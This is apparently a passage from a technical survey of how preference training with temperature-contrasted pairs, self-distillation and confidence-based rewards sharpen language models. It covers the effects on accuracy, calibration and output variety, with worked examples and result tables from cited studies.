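The samples at T = 5 were close to noise. Their average AlignScore was 24.66, compared with 57.68 for GPT-J's samples at T = 1 and 89.19 for its beam search summaries. In the earlier example of a model with one right token, one plausible alternative and 50,000 unlikely tokens, the right token has a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and about 0.0004 at T = 5. A summary sampled at T = 5 contains almost no believable false claims for a model to learn from.

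For the reversed pairs in the fourth row, DPO trained GPT-J to prefer noise to its own best summaries, yet the model lost only 1.6 points of AlignScore and kept writing ordinary summaries. A rough calculation suggests why. In the 50,000-token example, each unlikely token has a log-probability of −15.4, so a string of 50 has a log-probability of about −770. If training raises this to −760 and leaves the other summary's log-probability unchanged, the DPO loss at β = 0.5 falls from 0.69 to below 0.01. The noise is still so improbable that the model will never write it, so DPO can fit its labels almost completely without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

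The same arithmetic applies to pairs with the usual labels. A model can reach a low loss by lowering the probability of noise by ten nats and still write the same summaries as before. GPT-J did improve, so training must have changed something else as well, but a low loss is not evidence of that change.

Contrasting beam search with greedy decoding had the opposite effect and ruined the model. Its output had almost no wording in common with the human-written summaries, with a ROUGE-L of 0.87. It still scored 51.96 on AlignScore, twice the score of the T = 5 samples, so a middling AlignScore does not mean that half of a text is sound. Choi and colleagues suggest that training failed because the chosen and rejected summaries were too similar. The two share roughly half of their words, whereas a beam search summary and a T = 5 sample share about a tenth.

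Similarity between the chosen and rejected texts can do damage in two ways. First, most changes to the model move the probabilities of similar texts in the same direction, so raising one while lowering the other requires large changes. The loss therefore stays high, and training keeps changing the model. Second, the rejected text consists of tokens that the model considers likely, in the kind of context that occurs whenever it writes a summary, so lowering their probability harms ordinary output. Lowering the probability of random tokens after a run of nonsense does less harm because it mostly affects contexts that the model never reaches.

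Pairs of similar summaries are not always harmful. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) deliberately pairs the two most probable summaries from beam search. These differ only slightly, so the automatic metrics that label them can reflect differences in factual consistency rather than style. The labels therefore depend on the claims in each summary, whereas MPO labels a summary only by which decoder produced it.

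### The squeezing effect

Very improbable rejected answers can have another effect because of how the softmax function works. When training lowers the probability of one option, the total probability of the others must rise, and gradient descent doesn't distribute the increase evenly. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that builds on earlier work with Danica Sutherland.

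Suppose a model chooses the next token from four options, A to D, and training pushes one of them down. A gradient descent step of size η subtracts η(1 − p) from the logit of that option, where p is its probability. The step also raises every other option's logit by η times that option's own probability, so the most probable of the others gets the largest boost. With η = 1, the results are as follows.

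| Option | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

The step against D raises A's probability by 0.06, although D had only 0.01 to lose. Almost all of that gain comes from B and C, which nobody had labelled as bad. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a step hardly affects the negligible token itself but increases the sum by which softmax divides every score. Every option's probability then falls unless its own score has risen enough to compensate. The step against A raises entropy instead, because A has a lot of probability to lose and all the other options gain.

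Ren proves two parts of this for a simple classifier with fixed features. The rejected option always loses probability, and the most probable of the other options always gains it. The options in between only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected option is less likely.

Squeezing can make a model less truthful when the true answer is one of the middle options. If B is true, A is false and D is nonsense, a step against D makes B less likely and A more likely. The step keeps A, B and C in the same order, so squeezing resembles lowering the temperature, though not exactly, and leaves the model's top choice in that context unchanged. It can make the model pick that choice more often, but it cannot directly explain why MPO improved greedy summaries.

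Each DPO step pushes the chosen answer up while pushing the rejected one down. If both are options in the same context, the squeezing cancels, and only their two logits change, by equal and opposite amounts. In a pair of texts, the squeezing cancels only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the model predicts each text's tokens from a different context, and the two pushes no longer offset each other. A beam search summary and a T = 5 sample will usually differ from the first token.

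To test whether the effect survives in paired training, Ren used a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long, so they contained no preference to learn. The model's predictions became flatter when it was trained on the chosen sequences alone and more peaked when it was trained on both with equal strength.

Real models showed a similar pattern. Ren trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on two common preference datasets. After prolonged training, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and unrelated sentences had all become less probable. To find out where the probability had gone, Ren fed the model the chosen answer token by token and recorded the most probable next token at each position. The probability of these top tokens rose steadily during training. Such a model can end up repeating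 common phrases.

The unwanted drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. It is clearer to separate this observation from squeezing, which is one proposed cause, though *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as one phenomenon. Luo and colleagues changed the optimizer to counteract squeezing and trained Pythia-2.8B on human preferences for TL;DR summaries. Compared with ordinary training, the chosen summaries became more probable, and the model's most confident response stopped gaining probability.

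Another intervention supports the idea that improbable rejected answers are part of the cause. Ren first trained a model to imitate both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. The model's confidence in other responses then fell more slowly. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to a conventionally trained model's in 69 per cent of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60 per cent.

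### Whether squeezing matters over a whole training run

DPO pushes less on a pair as the model learns to label it correctly. The push is proportional to β(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model currently gives to the correct label. At the start a is 0.5, so with β = 0.5 this factor is 0.25. Once the gap between the two answers has widened by ten nats, a is 0.993 and the factor is about 0.003. Ten nats is a tiny change for a 50-token string of noise, so pairs like GPT-J's should soon stop having much influence. Pairs with rejected answers sampled at T = 1 should keep their influence for longer. Mistral, which trained on such pairs, gained more than GPT-J on both datasets, but LLaMA2 also trained on them and gained the least on TL;DR.

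Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that DPO doesn't reduce its updates enough for moderately easy pairs, where *a* lies between 0.8 and 0.99. At 0.8, the updates still have 40 per cent of their initial strength. Working with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model, they further reduced the influence of a rejected answer when the model already gave it a low probability. Their model scored 74.6 per cent on MMMU, a test that combines images and questions, compared with 71.1 for ordinary DPO. They also added a preliminary training stage to keep the model from becoming overconfident, so this difference alone doesn't isolate the effect of easy rejected answers, although they attribute most of the gains to the weighting.

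Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. Squeezing describes a single training step, and they warn that using it to explain a whole training run can mislead. To measure the two halves of DPO separately, they trained a model to completion and collected its greedy answers to new prompts. For earlier checkpoints, they then calculated whether the next step on the chosen answers, or on the rejected ones, would have made those greedy answers more likely.

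On prompts like those in the training data, the chosen answers accounted for most of the training effect, and the rejected ones had no clear role. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected answers at first pushed the model away from its final answers and only later towards them. Wang and colleagues interpret the early push as a useful restraint, because removing it lowered the model's win rate. They found the late shift in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

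MPO's test documents came from the same datasets as its training documents. If the finding carries over, the beam search summaries should have driven most of the improvement, and the noise should have contributed little. That is hard to reconcile with the poor AlignScore results of imitation, which used the same beam search summaries. Both could be true if the rejected summaries served mainly to limit training on the chosen ones. DPO stops training on a pair once the model favors the chosen summary by a wide enough margin, while imitation keeps training on every chosen summary at full strength. But the rejected answers that Wang and colleagues studied were coherent replies, and random tokens may behave differently.

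### A rival account of likelihood displacement

Won and colleagues explain the falling probability of chosen answers without invoking squeezing. They argue that the preferences in general instruction data reward many qualities at once, such as style, helpfulness and safety, so a model has to spread its probability over more kinds of answer to satisfy them all. Chosen answers usually start out among the model's more likely ones, so they lose probability as the distribution flattens. For Magpie-Pro, a dataset of machine-written instructions, Won and colleagues estimated that the distribution implied by the preferences had an entropy of 694 to 882 nats, compared with 418 for the reference model. The probability of the chosen answers fell during training, as expected under this explanation.

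The two explanations disagree about whether the probability collects on the model's most likely tokens, as Ren says, or spreads out, as Won and colleagues say. The evidence doesn't settle this, because it concerns different quantities. Ren directly measured how much probability the trained model gives its most likely tokens, but only at positions within given texts. Won and colleagues estimated the entropy of the distribution that the preferences imply. As the three-answer example showed, that entropy can exceed the reference model's even when training lowers the trained model's own entropy.

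The disagreement matters less for pairs that contrast a low-temperature answer with a very high-temperature one, because both explanations predict that such data will lower entropy. The chosen answer consists mostly of tokens that already have high probability under the model, so squeezing would raise its probability further. The labels also favour a narrow set of texts, which should sharpen the model if Won and colleagues are right. Choi and colleagues scored finished summaries and did not track these probabilities, so their results cannot confirm this prediction.

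## When lowering entropy raises accuracy

Training that only lowers a model's entropy can still make its answers more accurate. In the earlier three-answer test, sampling at T = 1 gives a true answer 44 per cent of the time, and greedy decoding does so 70 per cent of the time. Sharpening can narrow that gap. Researchers have made similar gains in code and mathematics without using any correct answers, though accuracy often fell again when training continued. There is little evidence of such gains on factual questions.

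Lowering entropy can improve accuracy more on programs and proofs than on short factual answers, partly because sampling errors accumulate over long outputs. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the answer, making these errors ten times rarer raises the share of correct 300-token programs from 74 to 97 per cent, but the share of correct three-token names only from 99.7 to 99.97 per cent.

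### Training on unchecked programs

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained the same model to imitate those solutions. They didn't run the programs or compare them with correct ones, and they filtered out only empty answers and single-line stubs.

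For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the solutions were sampled at T = 1.6, with unlikely tokens excluded. The sampler took the 20 most likely tokens (top-k 20) and kept the smallest set of them whose combined probability reached 0.8 (top-p 0.8). Training raised the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. On an older set of 374 problems, the share rose from 45.8 to 54.3 per cent. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points on the newer set.

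Changing the original model's temperature barely affected its score, which stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent at every temperature Zhang and colleagues tried. The trained model scored 11.8 points higher than the best of these results.

A series of shorter experiments tested the effect of the training temperature. Training a model on its own samples at T = 1 doesn't change it on average, because it already produces them at the right rates. Training it on samples drawn at T = 1.5 teaches it to behave at T = 1 as it used to behave at T = 1.5. Sampling the trained model at T = 0.8 should then match sampling the original model at 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. When the training samples were not truncated, a curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained 75 per cent of the variation in scores, and the best product was about 1.2. A model trained with an ideal preference loss on samples from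 two temperatures learns the same kind of rescaling.

Truncation raised the scores further. The table compares several runs with Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

| Samples used for training | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|
| None, recommended settings | 42.4% |
| None, best temperature tried | 43.5% |
| T = 2, no truncation | 48.1% |
| T = 2, top-k 10 (shorter training) | 49.7% |
| T = 1.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.8 (main run) | 55.3% |

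In the run without truncation, about 62 per cent of the training samples contained no usable code, and many of the others broke down into a jumble of languages partway through. The model still gained 5.7 points from imitating them, so the correctness of the samples cannot explain most of the improvement.

Rescaling doesn't fully explain it either. If the model had learned to reproduce those samples perfectly, the original model would have scored the same 48.1 per cent at the product of the two temperatures, here between about 1.6 and 2.2. The original model didn't come close to that score at any temperature tried. Unless the search stopped below that range, training must have changed more than the scale of the logits.

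### Removing the tail without narrowing the choice

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token works, such as a variable name the program has already fixed, but many unlikely tokens share some of the probability. At a "fork", several continuations, such as a loop or a recursive function, could lead to a working program. A low temperature reduces mistakes at locks, but it also makes the model take its most likely branch at almost every fork, including when that branch fails. A high temperature lets the model sample other branches but causes mistakes at locks.

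They built a toy problem in which the model must make a good first choice, then choose the correct token at one fork and three locks. The correct token has a probability of 0.75 at each lock but is only the second most likely at the fork. Before training, the best temperature is 0.64, with a success rate of 8.3 per cent. Training on truncated samples raises the probability of the correct token at a lock to 0.95. The model can then explore at the fork with less risk of error at the locks, so the best temperature rises to 2.09 and the success rate to 13.8 per cent.

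The real model changed in a similar way. Unlikely tokens became even less likely, while raising the temperature now spread the model's choices more widely among the most likely tokens. Its overall entropy could therefore fall even as its choices became more varied where variety was useful. For code, removing unlikely tokens seems to matter more than lowering entropy everywhere.

Using high-temperature samples as the rejected responses could also remove the tail, because they contain many improbable tokens and a preference loss makes those tokens less likely. But it would affect plausible alternatives differently. The next table uses the earlier model with one right token, one plausible rival and 50,000 unlikely tokens. The last row shows the ideal result of preference training at β = 1.

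| Distribution | Right token | Plausible rival | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Original model, T = 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| T = 2, ten likeliest tokens only | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Trained on pairs, chosen at T = 1, rejected at T = 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000005 |

Sampling at high temperature with truncation removes most of the tail and makes the rival to the model's favourite answer more common, while training on the preference pairs makes both the tail and the rival less common. In a program, the rival may be another algorithm that works just as well. In an answer about Australia's capital, the rival is probably a false name, and suppressing it improves accuracy as long as the model's favourite is the correct name, but if the favourite is false, the same training makes the correct name less common.

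To remove only the tail, a developer could sample both answers at the same temperature and truncate the token distribution only for the chosen one. At each token position, the ratio of the chosen answer's sampling probability to the rejected answer's is then the same for every token that survives truncation and zero for the rest, so the ideal reward would penalize the tail without favouring one plausible token over another. Zhang and colleagues used imitation rather than preference pairs, so their results don't show whether this would work. The summarization experiment gives some reason for doubt, because DPO can learn to tell nonsense from ordinary text while hardly changing what the model writes.

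### When unchecked samples do harm

Self-training on unchecked code does not always help. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions, and it got worse on two versions of LiveCodeBench. They sampled at T = 0.8. The Apple team had sampled at T = 1.6 with a closely related model of the same size, and that model gained 7.5 points. The lower temperature may have narrowed Qwen3-4B's choices, but the training problems and other settings also differed, so temperature may not be the cause.

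Results improved when the model checked its solutions before training on them. It wrote eight solutions to each problem and checked whether each one answered the original question, whether its facts and logic were sound, and whether it was correct. Each check ran five times, and any negative verdict eliminated the solution. After training on the rest, the model's score rose from 45.1 to 49.0 per cent on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 37.5 to 41.9 on the other. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, it rose from 59.3 to 69.3.

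The checks used no correct answers or stronger models, so they must have drawn on knowledge the model was not fully using when it wrote solutions. They can reject a solution to which the model assigns high probability, which a temperature label cannot do systematically.

Self-checking has limits on problems far beyond the model's ability. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to science questions that it had almost never solved. With no checking, it got 1.5 per cent right. Feedback from an untrained copy of itself raised this only to 2.1 per cent, but a checker that had learned from reference solutions raised it to 21.0 per cent, without seeing those solutions during the test. Training with outside information about correctness had enabled the checker to find mistakes that the untrained model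 missed.

### Sharpening compared with task reward

Mittal and colleagues compared the sharpening reward described earlier with a task reward for correct final answers, using otherwise the same reinforcement learning method. The difference between the best and last sharpening checkpoints reflects the collapse into very short outputs.

They also tested beam search and power sampling, which sharpen without training. Power sampling approximates sequence sharpening, which raises the probability of each complete text to a chosen power. It repeatedly rewrites part of a text, then keeps or discards the revision based on the probability the model assigns to the resulting text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Power sampling used a power of 4.

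| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, ordinary sampling | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Untrained model, beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 |
| Untrained model, power sampling | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| Sharpening, end of training | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Task reward, end of training | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 |

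Sharpening improved the accuracy of all three models at first, but accuracy had collapsed by the end of training. Finding the best checkpoint requires problems with known answers, because the sharpening reward keeps rising while accuracy falls. Training on the task reward did better than the best sharpening checkpoint in every column, and its gains lasted.

On the easier Math-500 problems, much of the benefit was available without training. Beam search with the untrained Qwen2.5 model beat training with task reward, though the trained models were at a disadvantage because they used ordinary sampling at T = 1. On the harder AIME problems, beam search made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model's most likely solution is often wrong.

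Mittal and colleagues conclude that power sampling also fails on the harder problems, but their figures leave room for doubt. At a power of 1, power sampling should behave like ordinary sampling, yet it scored 22.4 per cent against 29.5 on AIME 2024, and 47.7 against 58.3 with Qwen2.5 on Math-500. Something other than sharpening was therefore lowering the scores. Raising the power from 1 to 4 improved power sampling's AIME 2024 score by about five points.

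Milder sharpening did less damage. In another set of runs, the training target was the original distribution over whole texts raised to a fixed power. The temperatures and β fix the target for ideal preference pairs in much the same way. Qwen3-4B finished training at 35.2 per cent on AIME 2024 with a power of 1.25, well above its starting point, but at 22.2 per cent with a power of 2, well below it. Llama-3.2-3B made no lasting gain on Math-500 even at 1.25. A modest temperature contrast with a large β might therefore be safer than a strong one, although these runs also favoured short texts, which temperature pairs need not do.

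### Rewarding confidence or agreement

Other methods reward a model for confidence. Entropy minimization rewards answers whose tokens the model predicts with high confidence, and majority-vote training rewards answers that match the most common one among several samples. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that these and other methods that use only the model's own confidence all sharpen its initial distribution.

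Majority voting gives the majority answer a reward of 1, whether or not it is correct, and every other answer a reward of 0. The ideal update then multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β), as a one-point lead does in DPO. At β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.73 after one such update, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. Actual training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

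He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting did as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Different rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers.
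- Rewarding low entropy per token produced repetition.
- Majority voting declined more gradually.

He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding solutions to which it assigned high probability. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

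The two corrections show that sharpening can fix a greedy answer. In both cases, the solution the model rated highest as a whole was usually correct, but greedy decoding had missed it. Training made the greedy answer match that solution. The same two problems also changed from wrong to right even when the model trained on other problems, whose top-rated solutions were mostly wrong. Sharpening can therefore spread between problems, and training toward a wrong answer on one does not always make the model wrong on another.

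Over longer training, though, wrong labels are a serious problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on correct answers, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority-vote labels, performance improved briefly and then fell quickly. The labels had been getting less accurate before the fall, as the model trained on its own wrong answers and then repeated them in later votes. Removing the wrong labels kept performance stable, but doing so requires knowing the correct answers.

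Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains why this collapse is more likely with many training problems. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The model answers + with probability 0.6 on half the problems and − with probability 0.6 on the rest. With a majority vote over three samples, the average push towards the more likely answer is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is that answer's probability. At 0.6, the push is 0.048 in each direction, so the pushes cancel out on any parameter that all the problems share.

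Now suppose random noise moves every problem slightly towards +, so that the model's preference is 0.65 for + on the first half and 0.55 for − on the second. The pushes become 0.068 towards + and 0.025 towards −, so the shared parameter moves further towards +. This drift reinforces itself and can end with the model giving the same answer to every problem. If the preferences had started at 0.9, a similar shift would have made the push towards − stronger and cancelled the drift. The drift reinforces itself only when the preferences start below about 0.79.

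As the model trains, it becomes more certain of its answer to each problem, which eventually protects that answer from the shared drift. With more problems, each one receives a smaller share of the training and stays uncertain for longer, while the shared drift grows as fast as before. In Ding's formula, a model that starts at 0.7 on every problem can train safely on about five times as many problems as one that starts at 0.6. Simulations agreed with the theory. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

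Temperature-labelled pairs avoid part of this danger if developers collect them only once, from the starting model, because later mistakes then cannot change the labels. Collecting new pairs from each newly trained model would restore the feedback.

### From mathematics to facts

These results depend on a condition that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states for entropy minimization. The model must already give useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. Mathematics can meet this condition well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) checked 64 training problems and found that 94 per cent produced enough agreement for a majority-vote label, and that 86.7 per cent of those labels were correct.

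Majority voting can work much less well on factual questions. Simhi and colleagues tested three models on Natural Questions, and each got at least 60 per cent of the questions wrong in all six attempts, so majority-vote labels would have been wrong on most of that set. Mathematics problems can also be solved in many ways, so a vote across independent attempts can correct individual errors, whereas repeated attempts to recall a birthplace may all draw on the same false association.

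The Apple experiment found no sign of a gain in general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 80.2 per cent before training and 80.1 after, and none of the other four models with reported scores improved. The training problems were all about programming, so any gain on MMLU would have been a side effect. Training on factual questions might have helped more.

Won and colleagues provide evidence that bears more directly on both facts and preference pairs. DPO-PG, their sharpening variant of DPO, raises the chosen answer's probability without raising the rejected one's, which concentrates probability on the chosen answers. They trained Mistral-7B with standard DPO and with DPO-PG on two ordinary instruction datasets.

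DPO-PG did better overall on eight question-answering tests but worse on general instructions. It scored below seven of eight DPO runs on Arena-Hard, which compares models' replies to difficult requests, and below all eight on WildBench, a similar test. Won and colleagues conclude that concentrating probability helps with precise knowledge, while replies to general instructions are judged on a wider range of qualities.

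The eight tests measure more than factual recall, since they include everyday reasoning and school mathematics as well as MMLU and science exams. The chosen answers came from data meant to reward quality, so the labels could indicate which answers should get more probability. Labels based on temperature would have concentrated probability on the answers the model already made most likely.

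## What sharpening does to calibration and variety

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and always gives its first, second and third choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model is calibrated, so its first choice is right on 500 questions, its second on 300 and its third on 200. Ideal training on temperature-labelled pairs, with temperatures of 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.5, would cube each probability and rescale the results to add up to one. The last row of the table shows the limit as sharpening increases.

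| | Sampled answers that are true | Confidence in first choice | First choices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Third power | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Limit | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Sharpening makes the sampled answers more often correct, but the model's confidence less justified. The model's most likely answer is correct on the same 500 questions throughout, and greedy decoding would have scored 50 per cent before any training.

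How much sharpening harms calibration depends on how well calibrated the model was beforehand. If its first choice had been right on 780 questions instead of 500, the model would have been underconfident, and the same training would have raised its confidence to match its accuracy.

### Calibration error and what a new temperature can repair

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts a model's answers by confidence into bins, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In the example, all 1,000 first choices have the same confidence and fall into one bin, so the error is that bin's gap, which is 0 before training, 0.28 after sharpening to the third power and 0.50 in the limit.

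A low calibration error does not make a model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that a model that gives each of four options 25 per cent on every question has no calibration error, although it is only guessing. When they trained a model on calibration error alone, it moved towards this behaviour.

Temperature scaling, which chooses a new temperature using questions with known answers, can fully undo the sharpening in the example. Raising the temperature to 3 takes the cube root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which restores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

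A single temperature can restore calibration only if training sharpened the model's answers equally on every question. Suppose training raised the probabilities to the third power on 500 questions and left the other 500 alone. At T = 3 the first group is calibrated again, but confidence on the second drops to 39 per cent while accuracy stays at 50 per cent. At T = 2 the average confidence is about right, but it is 58 per cent on the first group and 42 per cent on the second.

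Real training on temperature-labelled pairs could easily be this uneven. With only one pair per question, the model gets no direct training signal when the two samplers return the same answer. When the answers differ, training may change which answer is most likely, and adjusting the temperature can't undo that.

### Calibration after ordinary preference training

Almost all measurements of calibration and variety come from ordinary preference training, in which people or models judge the answers, so they are indirect evidence about training on temperature-contrasted pairs.

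An early result fits the idea that such training mostly sharpens. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. Before preference training, the larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even those from TruthfulQA, as long as the prompt included the lettered options. After reinforcement learning from human feedback they looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests, so the training had acted roughly like lowering the original model's temperature to 0.4. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier training might cause distortions that changing the temperature could not fix.

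OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known by showing that the model was well calibrated before this kind of training and much less so afterwards. Xiao and colleagues later measured it in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The repairs they tested all use known answers, and include temperature scaling and further training on 3,000 questions with correct answers. The table gives calibration error in percentage points, first on questions from the same three sources as those 3,000 and then on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in the repairs.

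| Model | Same sources: unrepaired | Rescaled | Trained on answers | ARC: unrepaired | Rescaled | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Olmo2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Temperature rescaling removed 42 to 60 per cent of the calibration error on familiar sources. For Olmo2, it removed little of the error on ARC-Challenge, so no single temperature suited both sets of questions. Rescaling would have corrected these errors if preference training had uniformly sharpened a well-calibrated model. Preference training therefore seems to have changed confidence more on some questions than on others, although part of the remaining error may predate it.

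These errors are larger than is typical because Xiao and colleagues chose the four models for their poor calibration. They found that Meta's own version of Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. Training on answers did not reduce the models' accuracy. On the familiar sources, for example, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B's accuracy rose from 62.3 to 64.1 per cent.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference training's tendency to overshoot. If people prefer one answer to another 70 per cent of the time, the trained model may give it far more than 70 per cent of the two answers' combined probability. They argue that this overshoot carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

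### Token probability, answer frequency and stated confidence

These results concern the probability of a single token, the letter of an option, which is convenient to measure but can mislead. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested favoured option C because of its label, regardless of its content. A high probability for "C" may therefore partly reflect a bias toward the letter.

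Token probability is also hard to interpret when a model answers in its own words, because different phrasings split the probability of one claim. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Counting how often a claim appears among many samples avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues used such counts, from 30 samples per question at T = 1, to measure how well a model knows an answer.

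Sharpening a single choice changes both measures in the same way, but its effect on stated confidence is less predictable, because the model samples a phrase such as "I'm 90 per cent sure" like any other text. Suppose a model writes "90 per cent" with probability 0.6 and "60 per cent" with probability 0.4. Sharpening to the third power raises the probability of "90 per cent" to 0.77. If "60 per cent" had been the likelier phrase, sharpening would have made the model state lower confidence more often, even while raising the probability of its likeliest tokens.

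A model can also judge its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues showed models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability they gave to "true". On short-answer questions, the models judged better when they also saw five of their own samples, which often included rival answers. Sharpening would make these samples less useful because they would disagree less often. In the 1,000-question example, all five samples agree on 3 per cent of questions before training and on 29 per cent after sharpening to the third power.

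### How much variety models lose

An overconfident model's samples also tend to agree with each other. Mode collapse is the loss of variety across a model's samples, so that the same few answers keep recurring. For example, the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2* reports that Qwen3, asked for a random day of the week, picks Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for an even choice.

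Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety during the training of the 7-billion-parameter models in Olmo 3, an open model family. They compared Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, with Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. After each stage, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

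| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss of variety came before any preference training. Think was trained on answers from only two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first drop to that narrow source. DPO then had little variety left to remove from Think, but it removed much more from Instruct.

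The DPO stage is closer to temperature-contrasted training than most because it used the kind of pairs Geng and colleagues designed, which rely on a difference between two models instead of a judgment of each answer. Instruct's data also included pairs judged by GPT. The same kind of contrast can reduce a model's variety by almost nothing or by nearly a quarter, depending on the model's state when DPO begins.

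The models' outputs became less varied in meaning but not in wording. On a story-writing task, Think's average distance in meaning between outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of variety in words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Lowering the temperature would probably not do this, because it usually makes wording more predictable too. The effects of ordinary post-training are therefore an imperfect guide to what pure sharpening would do.

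Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, but 57 to 64 per cent remained on mathematics, so the models had also stopped using some valid solutions. On factual questions with one right answer, developers want the model to stop giving the wrong ones.

Sharpening may make the model keep a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, majority voting over 16 samples did worse than greedy decoding for every model. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the models converge on the misconception each question is designed to test. This happened with the original model too, so post-training did not create the problem. But a narrower distribution leaves fewer samples that contradict the misconception.

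Lost variety also limits further training. *PRISM* (2026) describes how repeated samples follow the same paths and leave reinforcement learning with little to explore. A second round of temperature-labelled training would also have fewer useful pairs, because the two samples in a pair would agree more often. In the 1,000-question example, samples at T = 0.5 and T = 1 agree on 42 per cent of questions before training and on 75 per cent after sharpening to the third power.

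### Why people's preferences can act like a temperature label

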